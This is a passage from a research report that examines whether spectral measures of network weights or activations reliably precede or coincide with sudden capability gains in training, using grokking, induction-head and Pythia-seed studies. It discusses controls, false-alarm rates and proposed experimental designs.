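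They also reproduced the three phases in a small linear model that learned to sort inputs into classes. The phases appeared when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer internal dimensions than classes. When either condition was missing, the rank grew and then leveled off. Language models meet both conditions because some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary is larger than the number of internal dimensions. The phases could therefore occur without any particular ability causing them.

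In one of their tests, they kept only the ten strongest directions in the activations of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and its accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 23%. Removing the strongest directions had little effect. At least for activations, a measure that looks only at the largest values could therefore miss most of what the model uses.

### A precursor that comes first automatically

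Billa makes the stronger claim that the collapse in the effective rank of activations reliably comes before a network learns a hard task, namely addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication. For each task, Billa measured RankMe on examples of that task and found its lowest point within the first 10,000 steps. The collapse counted as a precursor if this low point came before the accuracy onset, which it did in every case at all six network sizes.

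However, activations collapsed between steps 200 and 1,000 on every task, easy or hard, at every network size. The 100% figure covers only the middle difficulty level, and no network learned a hard task at that level before step 2,600. The collapse would therefore have come first even if it were unrelated to learning the task.

To check how much RankMe adds, one can compare it with an alarm that always goes off at step 1,000, regardless of the network's state. The next table does this for all three difficulty levels, leaving out one task that the smallest network never learned. The last column is calculated from Billa's table of onsets.

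| Network size | Gains that RankMe's low point preceded | Gains that came after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 parameters | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| 1.8 million | 100% | 9 of 9 |
| 7.4 million | 100% | 9 of 9 |
| 25.2 million | 89% | 8 of 9 |
| 85 million | 89% | 8 of 9 |

The fixed alarm does exactly as well as RankMe at every size. It misses two gains, both in one-digit multiplication, which the 25-million-parameter network learned at step 900 and the 85-million-parameter network learned at step 500. RankMe probably missed the same two.

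Billa repeated the experiment with three seeds and again found no exceptions at the middle difficulty level. But any early change that occurs at about the same step in every run, like the peak in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking*, would give the same result. The learning rate also rises over the first 1,000 steps, which might explain why all the collapses occur in that period.

Other results support the same conclusion. In the smallest network, two of the other four measures that Billa tried, one based on the curvature of the loss and one on gradients, also changed before every gain on a hard task. Early RankMe values separated easy tasks from hard ones but predicted the order in which a network learned the hard ones no better than chance. Billa acknowledges that RankMe doesn't predict the order in which abilities appear, but maintains that it predicts whether one will appear.

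Billa's own Pythia results cast doubt on that. The 2.8-billion-parameter model learned a logical deduction task slowly, with 0% accuracy through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Its RankMe on the task had reached its low point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, and Billa counts this as a warning that came about 49,000 steps ahead. The 410-million-parameter model's RankMe also collapsed at step 32, to a similar level, but its accuracy never exceeded 28% and later fell to 4%. Its collapse would therefore be a false alarm if such collapses count as warnings. The precursor rate includes only abilities that the models acquired, so it doesn't measure how common such false alarms are.

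Billa also trained a simple classifier to read the next character of the answer from each network's final-layer activity. Just before the smallest network learned two-digit addition, the classifier was right 75% of the time, while the network got 43% of the sums right. Billa takes this as a sign that the network contained the answer before it could use it. But the classifier was scored on single characters and the network on whole answers of two or three digits. If errors were independent, 75% accuracy per digit would give 56% on two-digit answers and 42% on three-digit ones. So the network may already have been using nearly all the information the classifier could find.

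### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, a measure unrelated to singular values, changes in a similar way early in training. It is lower when the weights can vary more freely around their current values without raising the loss. Researchers estimate it by sampling many sets of weights near a checkpoint, favoring those with low loss, and measuring how much higher their average loss is than the checkpoint's.

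Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve and divided training into stages at the points where it flattened out. They then looked for changes in behavior and internal structure during each stage:

| Steps | What the model learned | Change in the coefficient | Average change per 1,000 steps |
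|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which tokens tend to follow which | +26.4 | +29 |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases | +22.5 | +4.0 |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | +8.6 | +1.0 |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | +1.8 | +0.05 |

The coefficient changed about 19 times faster while the induction heads formed than it did afterwards (last column, calculated from the others), but it had changed even faster before they formed. Whether the induction stage looks unusual therefore depends on the stage it is compared with, as it does for weight spectra.

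Hoogland and colleagues checked their stages by looking for changes that happened at the same time, and they report similar stages with other seeds. Their main analysis doesn't compare the boundaries with control windows or with boundaries placed at random. This matters because the five stages cover the whole run, so any change in the model has to fall in one of them. A stricter test would check whether changes in behavior fit these boundaries better than random ones. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

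They also trained a much smaller transformer on regression problems, in which it had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. It learned to do this between steps 1,000 and 40,000, and its embedding matrices began to lose singular values near the end of that period. In Mehendale and Chopra's grokking networks, the largest spectral change similarly came after most of the gain. But the regression result also lacks time-matched controls.

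### Comparing seeds at the same checkpoint

*PolyPythias* comes closest to a time-matched comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues computed several statistics from the weights at each checkpoint, including the variance of the singular values. They then rescaled each statistic to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across runs of the same model size at the same checkpoint. This removes any change that all those runs share and leaves only the differences between them.

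They used these rescaled statistics to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. At 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs moved through the states in an unusual order, and only those two had spikes in the loss. In both, the variance of the singular values rose relative to the other runs, then fell sharply as accuracy dropped.

This suggests that a weight spectrum can distinguish a run from its sister runs when its abilities change. But these runs lost abilities because their training had become unstable, and instability may affect the weights very differently from learning something new. With only two such runs, it is also hard to know how often the spectral change would accompany the drop. The same rescaling would work for gains if they occurred at different times in different runs.

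### Abilities that arrive at different times

Baherwani and colleagues found such gains in the same Pythia runs. In their main task, the model reads a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, and has to supply that number. They date the ability to the midpoint between the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token is correct and the checkpoint before it.

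They also tested three other abilities:

- completing a word that appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- indirect object identification, which means working out which of two named people a sentence should end with

Word completion appeared early, as one would expect if it relies on induction heads. The other abilities appeared at more varied times, and in some runs they never appeared.

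The onset rule is all-or-nothing, but the gains also look sudden on a smooth score. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. However, each onset date comes from a single prompt, and different prompts for the same ability gave different dates.

Baherwani and colleagues investigated what had changed in the models by inserting attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a gain into the checkpoint just before it. An attention pattern records how much each token draws on each earlier one. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network could already do most of what the task required at the earlier checkpoint.

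This makes the query and key matrices the natural place to look for a spectral change, since they help determine the attention patterns. But a head's pattern also depends on the activations it receives from earlier layers, so it can change even if the head's own matrices don't. Baherwani and colleagues did not measure weight spectra, so their results don't show whether the spectra changed at these gains.

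### A study the public checkpoints would allow

Because the ten runs of each size share an architecture, a learning-rate schedule and a set of checkpoint steps but gain some abilities at different times, they suit the seed-swap test well. One possible design is:

| Choice | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Runs | The ten seeds at 410 million parameters, with the 160-million-parameter models as a second test |
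| Ability | Repeating a number sequence, which all ten runs learned at both sizes |
| Onset | The first checkpoint with the right answer, provided the next two are also right |
| Matrix | The product QᵀK for each attention head |
| Measure | Stable rank, averaged over all heads in the network |
| Window | From the checkpoint before the onset to the onset checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps |
| Test | Rank all ten runs by their change score at each onset date, then swap the dates between runs |

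The product QᵀK is better to measure than the separate matrices because scaling one up and the other down by the same factor doesn't change what the head does. Averaging over heads may hide a change in a few of them, but it is a cautious choice because a head in one run has no natural counterpart in another, since different heads can perform the same function in runs with different seeds.

Measuring only the 16 heads whose patterns made the most difference would bias the test. Those heads were selected because they changed at the run's own onset, so their spectra may also have changed more then than at other dates. To avoid this, the researcher would have to select heads in the same way for every combination of run and date.

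If the ten onsets fall in different windows, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign them to the runs, so the smallest possible p-value is far below 0.05. Suppose the runs are ranked at each date from 1 (smallest change) to 10 (largest change). With no effect, the expected average of the runs' ranks at their own onsets would be 5.5. An average of about 7 would give a p-value near 0.05, so the test could detect a moderate effect even if some runs showed no sign of it.

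The study should leave out onsets before step 1,000 because those checkpoints are unevenly spaced. It should also report results with and without the two unstable 410-million-parameter runs. Some smaller models never learned to repeat the sequence, which allows another comparison. These failed runs have the same settings as the successful runs of the same size, so they are better controls than the runs without weight decay in many grokking experiments.

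Differences in pace between runs could still confound the test, but indirect object identification could help to rule out that explanation. If a run learned to repeat sequences early but to identify indirect objects late, its general pace couldn't explain bursts of spectral change at both times.

The biggest limitation is the checkpoint spacing, because the ordinary change over 1,000 steps could hide a small burst. A null result would therefore rule out a large spectral change at these gains, but not a brief or small one.

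Retraining the models with more frequent checkpoints would improve the resolution. Baherwani and colleagues have done part of this. They trained 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps, with four seeds, and tested their abilities every ten steps. Saving the weights that often would allow much shorter windows. However, none of these models learned to repeat the number sequence, and with only four runs the p-value can't be lower than 1/24.

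Starting with their smaller experiments might take less compute. In these, they trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of the 16 input bits. It learned the outputs abruptly, at different times and in an order that varied with the seed. One short run can therefore provide several sudden gains, and runs with other seeds can provide controls at the same steps. Each run would still count as only one piece of evidence, but training dozens of runs this small would be easy.

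## Checking that a signal is real

Suppose the Pythia study finds that a run's attention matrices change more at its own onset than at the onsets of its sister runs. A small p-value would make chance an unlikely explanation, but others would remain. Five further checks can remove them:

| Check | False explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Freeze the rules in advance | The researcher tried many measures and reported the one that worked |
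| Train fresh seeds | The rule fits peculiarities of the runs used to develop it |
| Add blocked runs, in which the ability cannot form | The spectrum changes like this at that stage of training anyway |
| Change the training recipe | The signal depends on one learning rate, architecture or dataset |
| Intervene on the spectrum | Something else causes both the spectral change and the gain |

### Frozen rules and fresh seeds

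Freezing a rule means recording all of it, including the matrix, measure, threshold and definition of onset, before the test data exist. That leaves only one version of the analysis to count when correcting for multiple tests.

The new data should come from runs with new random seeds, because a threshold chosen to fit ten runs will usually fit them better than the next ten. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* includes an extreme example of variation between seeds, a counting task in which performance jumped suddenly as models grew for one seed and followed an almost straight line for another.

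Howe's forecasting study is the most thorough example of these checks. Howe recorded predictions in a public code repository before producing the data to test them, which is weaker than registering them with an outside body but makes later changes visible. One rule, fixed in advance, dated a gain to the point where a run reached half of its own highest score. A single outlier late in training broke that rule, much as the faulty reading did in the invented series earlier. Howe switched to an absolute threshold and reported the change.

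### The runs that never changed

Fixing the analysis rules in advance and testing them on new seeds doesn't help if the researcher looks only at runs in which the gain happened. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes this error in ecology. Ecologists look for signs that a lake or a coral reef is about to collapse, such as rising variance or autocorrelation (each measurement becoming more similar to the one before it). They can rarely experiment on such systems, so they often use historical records, which they choose because a collapse occurred.

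Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that could collapse purely by chance and selected only the cases in which it did. The data leading up to these collapses could be mistaken for an early warning, even though nothing in the system was making a collapse more likely. To avoid this mistake, they propose replicated experiments, which are much easier to run on small neural networks than on ecosystems such as lakes.

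A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013), found the same false warning in a system that can't collapse. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a quantity that random noise pushes around while a steady force pulls it back to zero. Then they kept only the series that happened to reach −4, which is about 3.6 standard deviations from zero. Before that point, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise. Large excursions are rare but fast, because the quantity has to take many steps in the same direction to get that far before the force pulls it back. A series of such steps has high variance and autocorrelation.

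Similarly, if a researcher studying weight spectra dates each gain to the largest jump in a noisy accuracy curve, some of those jumps will be random fluctuations. A fluctuation in the weights large enough to move accuracy may also move the spectrum. To check for this, the researcher can apply the same dating rule to runs that never gain the ability and measure the spectral change at their largest jumps.

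The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. In research on warnings, it means confusing how often a signal comes before a gain with how often a gain follows the signal. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies, uses Bayes' rule to separate the two. For a training run, the rule is

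P(gain | signal) = P(signal | gain) × P(gain) / P(signal)

Suppose 20 of 100 runs gain an ability, and a spectral signal appears beforehand in 19 of them. A study of only those 20 runs would find that the signal preceded the gain 95% of the time. But if the signal also appears in 40 of the other 80 runs, then only 19 of the 59 runs with the signal gain the ability, or 32%. If it appears in only 4 of the other 80, the figure is 19 out of 23, or 83%. The study of the 20 runs would report the same 95% in both cases.

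Billa's precursor rate counts only acquired abilities, so it doesn't measure how often the same signal appears when no ability follows. Similarly, even if effective rank always falls before grokking, a fall doesn't show that grokking will follow, because effective rank also fell in Mehendale and Chopra's runs that never generalized. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals despite having no sudden transition. Neural network training may be another such class, at least for spectral measures that drift in every run.

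A researcher can make almost any alarm catch every gain by lowering its threshold, but this also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate is not very informative by itself. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings therefore recommend plotting a receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold.

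### A 34,200-step lead that failed

Howe's preprint shows how a spectral signal can pass an initial test and still be wrong. It first uses 466 grokking runs, some with transformers learning modular arithmetic and others with simpler networks learning to read handwritten digits. Howe intervened in many of these runs, by adding a loss that pulled the representations of related examples together or by holding the total size of the weights fixed. These interventions changed the time before the gain by a factor of up to about 100.

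Howe scored each signal as an alarm that can go off once per run. The lead is the number of steps from the alarm to the gain. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the gain in which the alarm went off. Howe chose thresholds that kept this rate at or below 5% on the runs used for fitting.

One family of alarms used a spectral measure that needed no labels (correct answers). In validation, the alarm had a lead of 34,200 steps. Howe then tested it on fresh runs under rules recorded in advance, and it gave false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure for generalizing. Examining individual runs showed that it had mostly been detecting the intervention.

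Suppose an extra loss changes a network's spectrum at step 1,000, and the runs that receive it generalize at around step 35,000, while the runs without it don't generalize before training ends. An alarm that only detects the extra loss will have a lead of about 34,000 steps and no false alarms. But if the researcher adds the same loss to a run that can't generalize, the alarm will go off there too. A very long lead can therefore be a reason for suspicion, because the signal may reflect something the experimenter fixed at the start.

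The preprint doesn't say which matrix the failed probe measured. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) describes some of the same experiments. Its list of what Howe recorded during training includes the frequencies in the embedding, the clustering of representations and the overall size of the weights, but no singular values of weight matrices. The failure is therefore a warning about how to validate a spectral signal, but only weak evidence about weight spectra.

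On the arithmetic tasks, the blocked runs pushed every alarm that Howe tried over the 5% limit. Some networks had developed the structure needed for the task, but something else kept them from generalizing. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their gains. It would be hard to tell the two groups apart with any measure of progress, spectral or not.

### A precursor with a known mechanism

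Howe had more success with induction heads, using a signal based on how they work. An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with different seeds on an artificial language in which passages sometimes repeat. Howe counted the gain as having arrived once a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

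| Alarm | Rank correlation with the time of the gain | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both alarms put the runs in nearly the right order, even though Howe used hindsight to choose the best loss threshold. But the loss alarm went off only once the gain was under way. Its high correlation shows that a signal can closely track the timing of a gain without being useful as a warning.

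Howe had planned to compare the alarms by rank correlation alone, and by that measure the previous-token head was no better than the loss. Howe made the difference in warning time the main result only afterwards. Later tests with rules fixed in advance confirmed that the head gives a longer warning than the loss, so the change of measure does little harm here. But readers could not have known about the change without the recorded plan.

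If a spectral change always came within 50 steps of a sudden gain, and at no other time, it would clearly show that spectra change more at sudden gains, even if it never came before the gain. It would need to come first only to support the further claim that the spectrum can be used to predict a gain.

The correlation can't show that the precursor causes the gain, because both may simply come earlier in faster runs. Across 80 of Howe's runs, the alarm came after 74–90% of the time to the gain had passed (median 84%), roughly as expected if the runs differ mostly in pace. The causal link is credible here because researchers know how the two heads work together. No comparable mechanism connects a falling effective rank to any particular ability.

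### Blocked runs and the trap language

Howe also trained runs in which induction could not form. Ten used the same artificial language but without repetition, so copying from earlier text was never useful. Another five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of these 15 runs.

Howe had expected the alarm to give false warnings in the ten runs without repetition, because a previous-token head might form there for other reasons. None formed, because this language gave the network no other use for one. So Howe designed a "trap" language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. Previous-token heads then formed in all ten blocked runs, at steps 650 to 4,400, and the alarm gave a false warning every time.

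To address this, Howe required a second sign at the same test, a small early improvement on repeated text. On its own, this behavioral signal also gave false alarms, in 2 of the 10 runs that gained induction. Together, the two signals gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten successful runs, they put the gains in exactly the right order and appeared a median of 1,900 steps before them. Howe had fixed the combined rule before running the test.

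The trap language is especially relevant to weight spectra, because a spectrum can change with almost anything a network learns. If a blocked run learns very little, its spectrum may change little simply because of that. A better control would learn something else of similar difficulty at about the same time. If its spectrum changed just as much, the signal would indicate learning in general, which could still be useful to a developer but couldn't identify the ability.

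Preventing a model from gaining an ability always changes something else too. Removing repetition from the training data can affect the spectra directly, and a one-layer network has no second-layer matrices to compare. A spectral study should therefore block the ability in at least two ways that have different side effects. Some models fail to gain the ability without any change in settings, like the small Pythia models that never learned to repeat a sequence. Those runs avoid these side effects, but researchers can't produce them on demand.

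### What zero false alarms proves

Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs for the correctly chosen alarm. To see how much this proves, suppose the true false-alarm rate is q. The probability of no false alarms in n independent runs is then

(1 − q)ⁿ

The largest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%, or

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

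| Blocked runs, none with a false alarm | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An alarm that stays silent in ten blocked runs could therefore still go off in one blocked run out of four. Howe requires at least five runs without the gain for fitting and at least five for testing. That is far too few to confirm the 5% limit, which would take 59 silent runs. These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval for ten silent runs reaches 31%.

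The calculation also assumes that the blocked runs are a fair sample of the situations where someone will use the alarm. The original alarm went off in none of the ten blocked runs in the simple language and in all ten in the trap language, so the language mattered far more than the seed. A hundred more seeds in the simple language would have lowered the limit to about 3% without revealing the problem. The 9% limit from 33 runs is best read as applying to more runs like those 33, since a third language might have a different rate.

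### Changing the recipe

A signal that works under one training recipe may depend on details of that recipe. In the grokking runs, Howe fitted alarms to ordinary training and then tested them on runs with interventions. An alarm based on weight size worked in ordinary training, but its median lead fell to zero when the interventions broke the usual link between weight size and the gain. An alarm that combined several measures had a lead of 10,400 steps in ordinary training, but it also failed under the interventions because they disturbed the measures that had kept its false alarms low. A simpler probe of what the network had represented still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, though it was more prone to false alarms.

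*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) shows that the effect of weight size on grokking speed depends strongly on the training loss. Howe held the total weight norm at fixed values between 35 and 70, with three seeds per value. With the ordinary loss, increasing the norm by 10 made grokking about 31 times slower. With the extra loss that groups related examples, the same increase made it only 1.22 times slower. A spectral measure that mainly reflected weight size could therefore predict the timing of grokking well under the ordinary loss but poorly when the extra loss is added.

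The induction alarm did better when the training setup changed. Howe used the first 15 seeds to predict that the gain would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the prediction was right for all 15 remaining seeds. It also held in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. But the lead, the time from alarm to gain, became 2.27 times as long when the learning rate was halved and 2.35 times as long when the batch size was halved. Either change would stretch a typical lead of 975 steps to more than 2,200, far outside the predicted range.

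Howe therefore replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion, predicting that the gain would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. This held in all five runs at a learning rate that Howe hadn't used before. The new range is much easier to satisfy, since for an alarm at step 5,500 it is about 1,400 steps wide, compared with 300 for the original rule. However, the five gains fell within a narrower range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step.

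A spectral signal may carry over only partly to a new training recipe. The spectrum might still change most at the capability gain, but by a different amount or after a different delay. Before testing, the researcher should state which part of the result they expect to carry over. The most relevant part for this report is whether spectra still change more in onset windows than in time-matched controls. The researcher can refit the alarm threshold to the new recipe, as long as they test it again on runs not used for fitting.

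### Intervening on the signal

Even if a spectral change passes all these checks, something else could cause both the change and the gain. The grokking experiments tested one causal claim by capping the rank, which didn't make a network generalize sooner than its proper control. The opposite test is to prevent the spectral change and see whether the gain still occurs.

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tracked the entropy of the eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix, scaled so that 1 means all directions are equally strong and 0 means only one remains. In ten transformers, this entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized, by 1,020 steps on average. In a layer with 128 dimensions, an entropy of 0.61 would correspond to an effective rank of about 19.

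They then mixed the network's representations during training to keep the entropy from collapsing. This delayed grokking by 5,020 steps (p = 0.044). In a larger experiment with 30 seeds, they also rescaled the weights to match the overall size of those in ordinary runs. Grokking still came 8,304 steps later (p = 0.00005), so a difference in weight size can't explain the delay. However, 28 of the 30 networks eventually generalized.

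Mixing representations also scrambles information that the network needs, which could delay learning regardless of what happens to the entropy. Ruling this out would require a control that disturbs the representations just as much without preventing the collapse. In simpler networks without attention, the entropy collapsed and no grokking followed, so the collapse isn't sufficient for grokking. The mixing experiment is the closest existing test of whether a spectral change causes grokking, but it concerns activations and doesn't show what would happen if a weight spectrum were held fixed.

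Howe's grouping experiment has the sort of control that the mixing experiment needs. Howe trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 97, with an extra loss that pulled together the representations of examples in the same group. The form of the loss stayed the same, and only the groups changed:

| Condition | Runs that generalized |
|---|---|
| No extra loss | 10 of 10 |
| Groups share the correct answer, a + b | 22 of 30 |
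| Groups share the value of a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups of the same sizes as the answer groups | 0 of 20 |
| No extra loss, but weight size copied from the a + b runs | 0 of 15 |

The extra loss is the same for random groups and a + b groups except for how examples are grouped, so their different results show that the content of the groups matters. The a − b groups are wrong for addition but need the same wave-like features of a and b, and they did no apparent harm. These results support the idea that a network has to form suitable features before it can generalize. They give less support to Howe's stronger claim that the delay in grokking is simply the time those features take to form. If that claim were right, grouping by the correct answer should reliably speed up grokking, but the typical run was somewhat slower than its untreated counterpart at the two weaker settings and faster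 only at the strongest.

An equivalent experiment on weight spectra would compare two interventions that move the weights by the same amount. One would prevent the singular values from changing at the usual time, and the other would let them change. If only the first delayed the capability gain, the spectral change probably helps cause it.

### A spectral warning still to be scored

Hennick and Corlouer proposed a different spectral warning in *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (2026). According to Howe, their signal is the heat capacity of the 2-RDM, and they applied it to four kinds of transition. RDM usually stands for "reduced density matrix", which describes part of a larger system in quantum physics. In physics, heat capacity is large when a system's energy fluctuates strongly, as it often does near a phase transition. Nothing in Howe's description suggests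 that the 2-RDM is a weight matrix, so a warning from it wouldn't show that weight spectra change.

Howe says that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead time, no calibration of their predictions, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler signals. Their method covers four kinds of transition, more than most do, but success in all four would not show how often the signal appears when no transition follows. Howe's own failed probe is a good reason to measure that false-alarm rate before relying on the method.

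### What each result would allow

The conclusions in the next table assume that the researcher froze the rules, used fresh seeds and compared each onset with time-matched controls.

| Result | Conclusion it permits | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The spectral change coincides with the gain | Spectra change more at this gain than at other times | Both may follow the run's general pace, or have a common cause |
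| It precedes the gain and moves with each run's onset | The spectrum might give a warning, if false alarms are rare | The change may belong to an earlier stage that some runs never get beyond |
| It follows the gain | The spectrum may help to confirm a gain but can't announce it | The change may be cleanup by weight decay, with a size that says little about what the network learned |
| It is absent in blocked runs | The stage of training alone doesn't produce the change | The block may have suppressed the change directly, or there may be too few blocked runs |
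| It also appears in blocked runs | The change is not specific to this ability | The blocked runs may have gained another ability at that stage |
| It survives a new recipe | The link doesn't depend on the original settings | Its size, delay and alarm threshold may need to be measured again |
| Preventing it delays the gain, and a matched disturbance doesn't | The change probably helps to produce the gain | The matched disturbance may differ in some way that nobody measured |
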